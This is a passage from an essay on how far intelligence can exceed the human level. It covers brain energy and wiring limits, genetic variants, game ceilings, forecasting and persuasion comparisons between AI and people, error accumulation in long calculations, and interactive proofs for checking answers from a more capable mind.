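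Language took our ancestors past the first ceiling, because shared ideas can hold thousands of strangers together. Miles thinks they reached the second at the same point. Once culture holds groups together instead of genes, he says, natural selection has nothing left to act on, so people are under no pressure to get smarter. He expects the same to happen on every planet, so aliens should have an average IQ of about 100. (That figure means little, because any species that wrote its own IQ tests the way we do would have an average of 100.)

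Miles builds on *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The book lists eight transitions, starting with self-copying molecules and ending with the change from primate societies to human societies with language. They mostly involve new ways of storing and passing on information, which supports Miles's claim that language was a real break. The list does not support his claim of a second ceiling, because evolution continued after the earlier transitions. The first cells with nuclei, for example, have descendants as different as oaks and octopuses.

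Culture doesn't stop selection either. Selection needs only inherited differences that affect how many children people leave, and culture can change which differences matter. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning. In several human populations that kept herds, genes that preserve this ability into adulthood became common within the last 10,000 years.

If either of two genetic studies is right, selection has not stopped acting on genes related to intelligence. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants linked to longer schooling had fewer children, so those variants became slightly rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990. In a 2024 preprint on ancient DNA from Europe and western Asia, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues found that variants linked to higher intelligence-test scores today had become more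 common over thousands of years, though nobody knows what those variants did for early farmers.

A weaker version of Miles's argument is more plausible. Perhaps selection for intelligence becomes slow and erratic in large societies, while culture changes quickly. A species would then stay at about the intelligence it had when it first became capable of civilization. Bostrom starts from nearly the same premise but concludes that there is probably plenty of room above us. The two conclusions are compatible because Miles is talking about how far intelligence can get "naturally". Even if he is right, his ceiling does not apply to minds that somebody designs.

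### What a better brain would cost

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Doubling that would take another 400 or so kilocalories a day, about four bananas. Needing that much more food would be trivial for most people in rich countries but could be fatal for a forager in a bad season. So scarce food may have limited our ancestors' brains to a size that has little to do with how well a brain could think. A brain that used twice the energy would also produce more heat, which the blood would have to carry away.

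Wiring is a harder problem. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, it would have eight times the volume, but signals would have twice as far to travel. In nerve fibers without myelin, a fatty insulation, signal speed rises only with the square root of the fiber's diameter, so a fiber would have to be four times as thick to keep the travel time the same. With 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, it would take up 32 times the space.

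Insulated fibers would need only eight times the space, because their speed rises in direct proportion to their diameter. But the whole brain would also be eight times larger, so there would be no room for the extra fibers that extra neurons would need.

Thinner nerve fibers would save space, but evolution has already made some of them about as thin as they can be. Their signals depend on tiny gates in the membrane, which sometimes open at random. One gate opening by chance makes no difference in a thick fiber, but Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that it can set off a false signal in fibers thinner than about a tenth of a micrometer. The thinnest fibers in brains are about that size.

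In *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), the neuroscientist Michel Hofman tried to estimate the size at which such costs would stop a brain like ours from improving. He put the maximum processing capacity at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the size of a modern human brain, and argued that a larger brain would be less efficient. He extrapolated from the brains of living primates to a size that no primate has reached, so the figure is very uncertain. But even this argument for a limit on evolved brains places it well above the human level.

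The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head more than an adult's. A newborn's brain is at most about a third of its adult size, and it could in principle grow for longer after birth. That would mean a longer childhood, which has its own disadvantages.

Psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that we aren't smarter already, despite the advantages of being smarter, because more of one ability often means less of another. For example, stimulant drugs can help people who have trouble concentrating but make people who already concentrate well do worse. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could greatly improve a brain by increasing just one thing about it. It's less clear that abilities in general trade off against each other. If they did, people who are good with numbers should tend to be worse with words, but they tend to be better.

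Machines avoid most of these limits. A signal that moves at 10 meters a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimeter brain. In the same time, a signal in an optical fiber travels about 3,000 kilometers. Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip can switch billions of times a second. But brains run on 20 watts, and today's computers often need far more power for similar work. The comparison shows that minds could be much faster than ours, which Deutsch accepts, but not that they could be of a higher kind.

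### A brain with the best existing genes

Intelligence above the human level may also be possible without a larger brain or a new design. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) argues that genetic variants people already carry could combine to produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

Hsu estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount. Their effects add up like coin tosses. If you toss 10,000 coins, you should get about 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50. Getting 5,300 heads would be six standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a billion tries. Getting 10,000 heads is also possible, and would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu places the mathematician John von Neumann at about six standard deviations above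 average in intelligence, and thinks that about 100 are possible.

Hsu's own more detailed model gives a possible gain of about 30 standard deviations, rather than 100. In that model, the variants that lower intelligence are rare. An average person has about 1,000 of them, and someone three standard deviations above average has about 900. Each standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 33 fewer variants, so removing all 1,000 would add about 30 standard deviations.

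This would still be enormous, and Hsu's main claim doesn't need all of it. He thinks some possible person would be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human. Such a person would be 12 standard deviations above average and have about 400 fewer harmful variants than usual.

Breeders have produced changes on this scale in plants and animals. In an experiment begun in the late nineteenth century, researchers have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, and the two strains now differ by about 32 times the standard deviation of the original population. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens.

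Hsu's calculation depends on genetic effects continuing to add up. He has good evidence that they roughly do within the normal human range, but he extends the pattern far outside it. He thinks height has a similar genetic basis, so the same calculation should apply there. Thirty standard deviations would add about two meters, making an average man nearly four meters tall. His weight would increase much faster than the strength of his bones, and he would probably have trouble standing up. A brain may have similar problems long before it has all the best variants. A brain without any harmful variants might also just be a human brain in perfect working order, since repairing faults is different from improving a design.

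Hsu's figure of 10,000 variants is also rough. He had data on only a few thousand people, and the effect he was looking for was smaller than the statistical noise. A 2022 analysis of about three million people supports the general picture. It found nearly 4,000 variants associated with longer schooling, each with a tiny effect. We can't infer from any of this how much more a person 12 standard deviations above average would understand, because standard deviations measure only how unusual a score is.

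People have already risen above their earlier level without any genetic change. Hsu notes that raw scores on intelligence tests rose by the equivalent of up to 30 IQ points over the last century or so, and compares this to the rise in average height as nutrition improved. James Flynn, for whom the rise in scores is named, thought that people had become much better at certain kinds of abstract thinking, not more intelligent overall. On either account, the average person in 1900 performed well below what human brains can do.

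### Games with a best possible result

A more capable mind can't always do better. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two careful players always draw. A child can learn to play perfectly, so Tyson's aliens could at best draw against that child.

Checkers is much harder, but the best humans came close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw.

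Chess and Go turned out to have a lot of room above the best humans. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating is 2882, and the top programs are rated around 3,600. These ratings aren't strictly comparable, because programs earn theirs against other programs. If the gap were really 700 rating points, Carlsen could expect to score about 2 points in 100 games against a top program. But chess probably has a ceiling, and the top programs may be close to it, since they nearly always draw when they play each other from the normal starting position.

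People have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and professionals study it from childhood. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players ever, by four games to one. The next year a new version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. So thousands of years of effort had not brought people near the limit, which nobody could have known from watching human champions.

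### How much is chance?

In many tasks outside games, chance or chaos limits how well anyone can do. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, it is 128 times as large after two weeks, and measuring the weather twice as accurately gains only two more days. A better mind with the same measurements would soon reach the same limit.

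The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think human performance is already near the limit in some important areas. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that relatively few real-world mental tasks allow AI to far surpass people, as it does in chess. They attribute the gap in chess mainly to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most tasks. Speed may not fully explain the gap even in chess. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a program that chooses its moves without looking ahead and reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people.

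In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. In both areas they expect a lot of "irreducible error", which remains however good the judgment is.

Suppose the available evidence gives an event a 70 percent chance. One common score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over many such events, a perfect forecaster who always says 70 percent will average 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22, which is only slightly worse. But the 70 percent depends on the evidence. A forecaster who found out more might be able to tell which of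 these events were almost certain and which were unlikely, and would then score much better.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 text conversations. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

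The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people beyond the control group, and how many more points the AI systems moved them.

| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
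| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead in the last row comes from a slightly different calculation, by which the AI led the same debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual human did better than the AI average.

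This is strong evidence that there was room above expert humans in persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. But the AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from writing more text, faster. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

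So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that speed is an important human limitation, but wrong if they thought it wouldn't matter in persuasion. At human speed, the AI showed no sign of a higher kind of persuasive ability. It might do better with a different approach, because all the AI systems were told to persuade by giving information, which suits long messages.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the fourth experiment comes closer to testing that. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and professional canvassers by 6.6 percent. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20 for that reason. Nobody has shown that AI is better than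 a skilled con artist at persuading people to do something that would really harm them.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. People's existing opinions may limit lasting persuasion much more than the persuader's ability does.

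### Forecasting

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 over 99 questions in early 2026, which is too close to zero to show that the humans were really better. But nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

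On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The result calls for some caution, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and the questions covered only about four months. The scoring also rewards forecasters who are close to the right answer for longest, which may favor a program that can check the news constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

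In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the mismatch and plans to test humans again.

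A tie between machines and people is hard to interpret. If people were already close to the limit, machines would catch up with them and then stop improving. But machines on their way to a much higher level would also be tied with people for a while.

Results from prediction markets give some support for a nearby limit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market prices they were given with the questions. But a market price combines the knowledge of many traders, so it can be very hard to beat even when much better forecasts are possible.

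One AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That takes about 16 successful double-or-nothing bets in a row, which would happen by luck about once in 55,000 attempts. If enough traders take such risks, one of them might succeed without special skill, although this trader's result is more impressive because he or she had built a forecasting system.

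*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. For forecasting, that judgment is premature. AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, but their lead over the best is small or uncertain. They also have obvious faults. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, they can't read some web pages that people can. Experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think they are still worse than top superforecasters at predicting what would happen if something else happened first. Fixing these faults should improve their forecasts, unless the remaining errors are mostly due to chance.

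## How a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results

A small advantage in ability can have an enormous effect on results in one kind of task and none in another. Tyson expects a mind slightly better than ours to leave us far behind, and he imagines alien toddlers who can match Hawking, but a 1 percent difference wouldn't by itself guarantee that.

### Long chains of steps

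In a long calculation, a single mistake can ruin the result. Suppose someone gets each step right with probability *p*. They get two steps in a row right with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>, and *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. To find how long a calculation they will finish correctly half the time, set *p*<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*, using natural logarithms:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

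| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

If a person's accuracy on each step of a calculation rises from 98 to 99 percent, the length of calculation they can expect to get through before making a mistake doubles. The same one-point gain makes almost no difference to someone who starts at 50 percent, because people at 50 or 51 percent usually make a mistake within the first two steps.

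The jump near the top is less surprising if you count mistakes instead of successes. Someone who improves from 98 to 99 percent succeeds only about 1 percent more often but makes half as many mistakes, so they get about twice as far before making one.

The formula assumes that earlier steps don't affect the chance of a mistake, and that nobody corrects mistakes. But people can check their work. Suppose someone who is right 98 percent of the time does every step twice and starts the step again if the two answers differ. A mistake gets through only if they make the same one both times. If two mistakes on the same step match one time in ten, that happens about once in 25,000 steps, and they have an even chance of finishing more than 16,000 steps without letting a mistake through. For little more than twice the work, they get much further than someone who is right 99.9 percent of the time and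 never checks. But checking doesn't help if they have misunderstood the rule and make the same mistake every time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models on a chain of very easy steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best of them had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step, its chance would have fallen to 50 percent only after about 69 turns.

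The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as they went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier answers that the models could see. The more wrong answers it contained, the more mistakes the models made on later steps. Larger models coped better with a long record, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

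In another test, models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each number were a separate step with a constant chance of error, GPT-5 would get about 99.99 percent of steps right and Gemini about 99.8 percent. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then explain why GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini. But a calculator can add thousands of numbers without a mistake, so a model could get much further without understanding anything more.

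Small gains can also make steady progress look like stagnation. For the chain to keep doubling in length, starting from one step, a system's accuracy per step has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96 and then 98 percent. Each doubling requires a smaller gain than the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made up of short tasks can give a false impression that AI progress is slowing.

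### Repeated contests

Suppose one of two players has a 51 percent chance of winning each game, and there are no draws. You can learn almost nothing from a single game about who is better. Over 100 games, the better player wins a majority about 54 percent of the time. Over 1,000 games this rises to 73 percent, and over 10,000 games to about 98 percent. In 10,000 games the better player can expect to finish 200 wins ahead, and luck typically changes that margin by only about 100.

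How much this matters depends on how the prize is divided. If every win pays a dollar, the better player ends up with about 4 percent more money than the weaker one. But if the whole prize goes to whoever wins the most games, the better player will almost certainly get it, even though nobody could see the advantage in a single game.

Natural selection can magnify small advantages even more, because the gains compound. If a genetic variant gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving children than other people, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles about every 70 generations. After 1,000 generations, the ratio would be about 21,000 times its starting value, unless the variant died out by chance while it was still rare. So our ancestors' brains could have changed a great deal through improvements too small to notice in any individual.

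Tyson's aliens might beat us in every long contest for the same reason, even if we could follow every thought they had.

### Looking further ahead

Small advantages make very little difference in some kinds of search. Suppose a game offers 30 moves in every position. Looking one move ahead means considering 30 positions, two moves means 900, and three means 27,000, so each extra move takes 30 times as much work. A mind that was 1 percent faster would see only about three-thousandths of a move further ahead, and even a mind 1,000 times as fast would see only about two moves further.

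A commenter on psychiatrist Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, used this idea to explain the history of computer chess. Early programs mostly examined every sequence of moves up to a certain length. Although computers became exponentially faster, the programs could look only a little further ahead each year.

Strong human players examine far fewer moves because they have learned which ones to ignore. A player who can dismiss 25 of the 30 moves at a glance can look four moves ahead by considering 625 positions. A player who considers all 30 must examine 810,000. Knowing which moves to ignore therefore has the same effect here as examining positions about 1,300 times faster.

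This looks like an advantage in what Bostrom calls quality, but it isn't necessarily an ability that other people lack. Chess players learn much of it through practice and teaching. If the aliens' advantage came from knowing where to look, they might be able to teach us some of it too.

### Thresholds

Being able to hold one more item in memory might turn failure into success at relational matching, and other problems may have similar thresholds. If a problem requires holding seven items in mind, someone who can hold only six will always fail, unless writing one down helps. Someone who can hold eight has no advantage on that problem over someone who can hold seven.

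A threshold like this also affects only the problems that share it. If the first of a thousand problems required holding one item in mind, the second two, and so on, holding one more item would let you solve only one more problem. A small improvement has a large effect only if many problems become solvable at the same point, or if solving one problem makes many others solvable. Learning to read lets a child learn many other things, and learning to talk may have done the same for our ancestors.

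### Within the top one percent

Psychologists have followed very able children into adulthood to see whether differences in ability among them affect how much they achieve. Many people believe that intelligence beyond an IQ of about 120 doesn't help anyone achieve more, an idea called the threshold hypothesis.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe more than 2,300 people in the top 1 percent for ability who took the SAT, an American college admission test, at about age 13. More than 25 years later, the bottom quarter of this group had done much better than the general population, but the top quarter were even more likely to have achievements such as doctorates, patents and scientific publications.

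If the group followed the usual bell curve, its top quarter would average only about 11 IQ points higher than its bottom quarter. The results were more striking among two groups of people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Between 37 and 44 percent of them had doctorates, compared with less than 2 percent of the population, and between 9 and 15 percent had patents, compared with about 1 percent.

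Abler children may achieve more partly because they get into better universities and earn higher degrees. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested part of this explanation by following 1,586 people in the top 1 percent of ability and comparing those with the same level of degree. Within each level, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

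Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research on creativity and found little consistent evidence of a threshold. Several of the studies that seemed to find one were small, and they disagreed on where it was. But Wai and Brown also report a correlation of only about 0.2 between mental test scores and creative achievement in the general population.

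These findings are compatible because a small difference between groups can greatly change how many people reach a rare achievement. Suppose that ability, effort, opportunity and luck add up to a total, and that only people whose total is at least three standard deviations above average get a patent. About 1 person in 740 would get one. In a group whose average total was half a standard deviation higher, about 1 in 160 would, which is more than four times as many. If people needed only an average total, the same difference would raise the success rate from 50 to 69 percent. So a large difference in the number of patents doesn't show a large difference between the people.

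The results of these studies may also reflect schooling, not just ability. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a reader of Stewart-Williams quotes the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95 percent of the participants in one study had received some form of accelerated schooling. Something nearly everyone received can't by itself explain why some did better than others. But the children with the highest scores may have received more help, and nobody knows how well they would have done without any.

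Able people in these studies also differ on more than one scale. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* argues that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field. In one group described by Lubinski and Benbow, people who had published in the humanities or social sciences tended to have been stronger in verbal than in spatial reasoning at 13, while people with patents tended to have been stronger in spatial reasoning.

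### How wide is the human range?

The top 1 percent may contain a large part of the range of human intelligence. Lubinski (2009) writes that it starts at an IQ of about 137 and that scores go beyond 200, so it covers more than a third of the range. But this estimate treats IQ points as equal units of intelligence and depends on the most extreme scores, which are the least reliable because so few people score that high.

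*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looks at what people can do instead of their IQ. It argues that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. Programmers may differ by a similar amount, though people dispute this.

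Scores like those in the Putnam competition depend heavily on how hard the questions are. A zero on the Putnam doesn't mean a student knows no mathematics. If the same students had to add two-digit numbers, nearly all would get full marks, and the range of scores would look tiny.

Shockley explained his finding by proposing that research requires several abilities whose effects multiply. A scientist has to choose a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, write it up and so on. If there are eight such abilities, a scientist who is 50 percent better than another at each will produce about 25 times as much. A scientist who is only 1 percent better at each will produce about 8 percent more, so eight abilities aren't enough to turn a very small advantage into a large one.

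### How long programs took to cross it

The history of AI offers another way to estimate the width of the human range. If the range is narrow, a program that can just about match a beginner should soon overtake the best human. In several games it took decades:

| Game | Beginner level | Above the best humans | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
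| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives the dates for checkers, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives those for chess. The dates for Go are from Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and those for StarCraft, a war video game, are from Korzekwa (2020). The early dates are rough. For example, the chess estimate relies on a graph that gives no source for its first rating.

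Chess programs seem to have kept improving at about the same rate after they surpassed the best human players. Between 1957 and 2006, the best programs gained an average of about 43 rating points a year. Over the next 14 years, when they were already better than any human, they gained about 47 a year. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is approximate.

Programs for recognizing objects in photographs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). In chess, by contrast, the first complete program may already have been as good as a beginner. So the range of human ability looks narrow in image recognition and wide in chess.

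Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex suggests a possible reason why training makes more difference in chess than in recognizing objects. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it is extremely slow despite the computer's power. Human brains may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, because they evolved to do other things. A beginner would then use very little of the brain's power and a champion much more. Brains recognize objects more directly, which might explain why untrained people are already fairly close to trained ones at that task.

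Alexander doubted this explanation because of self-driving cars. Driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, but in 2017 he thought such cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. He considered whether a program might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average stays within the human range for years. For example, a car with perfect reflexes might still drive badly on ice. This is plausible, but he found it surprising that the averages fell in the human range so often.

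It is less surprising given which contests people hold. People compare themselves with machines when both have a chance of winning. As one of his readers pointed out, nobody organizes matches between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets. Electronic calculators surpassed nearly everyone at arithmetic as soon as they existed, but lists of famous contests leave out such cases. The games therefore make machines seem slower to cross the human range than they generally are.

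The times in the table also depend on how many people worked on each game, how fast their computers were and what methods they used. In 1997 a leading Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. No program beat a professional in an even game until late 2015, but AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol the following March. AlphaGo had a better way of choosing which moves to consider than earlier programs did.

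More recent AI systems have sometimes moved quickly through the top of the human range. On Metaculus, for example, the AI team nearly caught up with the professional forecasters within about a year. The team crossed only part of the range, from somewhere below the professionals to about their level, but its progress is a reason not to assume that AI will always take as long to cross the range as it did in chess.

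Alexander's most radical suggestion is that humans are so far above other animals that the differences between people are large too. He imagines an IQ scale for all animals, on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A program that improved at a steady rate would then spend most of its time within the human range. The numbers are invented, and he doesn't claim otherwise, but they illustrate how Einstein could be far above an average person even if every human is far above every chimpanzee.

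### Similar brains, different results

Yudkowsky put Einstein and the village idiot close together on his line because their brains are so similar. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects that similar brains don't imply a narrow range of ability. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If you built a car as fast as the slowest of these, you wouldn't necessarily soon have one as fast as the best. A slow rocket car may simply have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, while designing a rocket car from scratch might take two centuries.

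Some people may likewise have a damaged version of a design that works well in others. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. Grace argues that people would therefore differ in intelligence whether the human brain was easy or hard to improve, so we can learn little from these differences about how hard improvement is.

Grace adds that a dead person's brain can look much like a living one, though AI became more capable than a dead person long ago. One reader replied that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that a similar structure isn't enough.

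The genetic disease phenylketonuria shows how much a tiny difference can matter. A change to a single DNA letter can disable an enzyme that breaks down part of the protein in food. A child who inherits faulty copies of the gene from both parents and eats a normal diet will usually develop a severe intellectual disability, even though only a tiny percentage of their DNA differs from a healthy child's. A special diet started soon after birth can largely prevent the disability.

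Tyson is right that a very small difference in DNA can have an enormous effect on a mind. But phenylketonuria is an example of damage, and one random change to a complicated machine is much more likely to break it than to improve it.

The same evidence counts against Yudkowsky's placement of all humans in a narrow band on the scale of intelligence, at least if the scale measures what minds can do. Two people with nearly identical brains can be as far apart in ability as a chess beginner and a world champion, so having similar brains is no reason to place them close together on the scale.

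A wide range of human ability doesn't show how much room there is above it. In both checkers and chess, beginners are far below champions, and programs took decades to cross that gap. But Marion Tinsley was already close to perfect at checkers, while the best chess programs gained hundreds of rating points after passing every human player.

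## Whether humans could follow what a more capable mind understands

Grandmasters study and learn from the games of chess programs that are now far stronger than any human player. Tim Urban expects a more capable species' work to be as incomprehensible to us as a skyscraper is to a chimpanzee, but we might still be able to do several things with a result we could never have produced.

### Four ways of having a result

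The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*<sup>2</sup>. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A person can have this result in four ways:

- **Use it.** Someone who has only been told the rule can work out that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000.
- **Check it.** Someone with a calculator can add up those 100 numbers and confirm the total.
- **Follow each step.** If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*<sup>2</sup>, then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*<sup>2</sup> + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. A student can agree with every line of this and still find the result surprising.
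- **Grasp why it holds.** Picture a square of dots with *n* on each side. To make it one dot larger each way, you add *n* dots along one side, *n* along another and 1 in the corner, which is always the next odd number.

Someone who has grasped the reason can do more with it. They might see that adding a layer to a cube of dots works similarly, so that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 makes a cube of 64 dots. They might also grasp the idea of a proof without working through every line.

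A chimpanzee can at most use what humans have worked out. Ayumu could use a touchscreen, but he couldn't check a claim about how it works.

### Checking without finding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To find the factors of 8,051, you could try dividing it by each prime in turn, and you would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. But if someone tells you the factors are 83 and 97, you can multiply them to check in seconds.

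A clever method can shorten the search. Because 8,051 is 90<sup>2</sup> − 7<sup>2</sup>, it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But nobody knows a method that makes factoring easy for very large numbers. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

So Tyson's aliens could give us many answers that we would never find but could easily check. Other claims have no obvious short check. Suppose the aliens say that White can force a win from a certain chess position. Showing us the first move wouldn't be enough, because White needs an answer to everything Black might do. If Black has 30 possible replies on each of ten turns, there are about 590 trillion sequences of replies.

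We could still become convinced by asking the right questions. Suppose a color-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and his friend says they are different. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. If she can't see a difference, she will be right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So after 20 correct answers in a row, he can be nearly certain that she sees a difference he can't.

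In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that this kind of questioning is extremely powerful. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, is that two sets of problems are the same. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes the question of who can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. IP, short for interactive proof, is the set of problems for which a prover with unlimited ability can convince a checker with limited time, while a dishonest prover will almost certainly fail.

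The main trick is to turn the claim into a sum. For example, the formula 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, has four values, 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. A formula with 300 unknowns would have more values than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the checker could never add them up.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 10. The checker can catch the lie as follows:

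1. The checker asks the prover to add up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* unknown. The true answer is 7*x* + 1, which gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, for a total of 9. To get 10, the prover has to give a false answer, such as 8*x* + 1.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, such as 5. The false answer gives 41 and the true one gives 36. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover almost certainly has another false number to defend.
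3. The checker asks for the formula with *x* = 5 and *y* unknown. The true answer is 16*y* + 10, but its values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to only 36. To get 41, the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 21*y* + 10.
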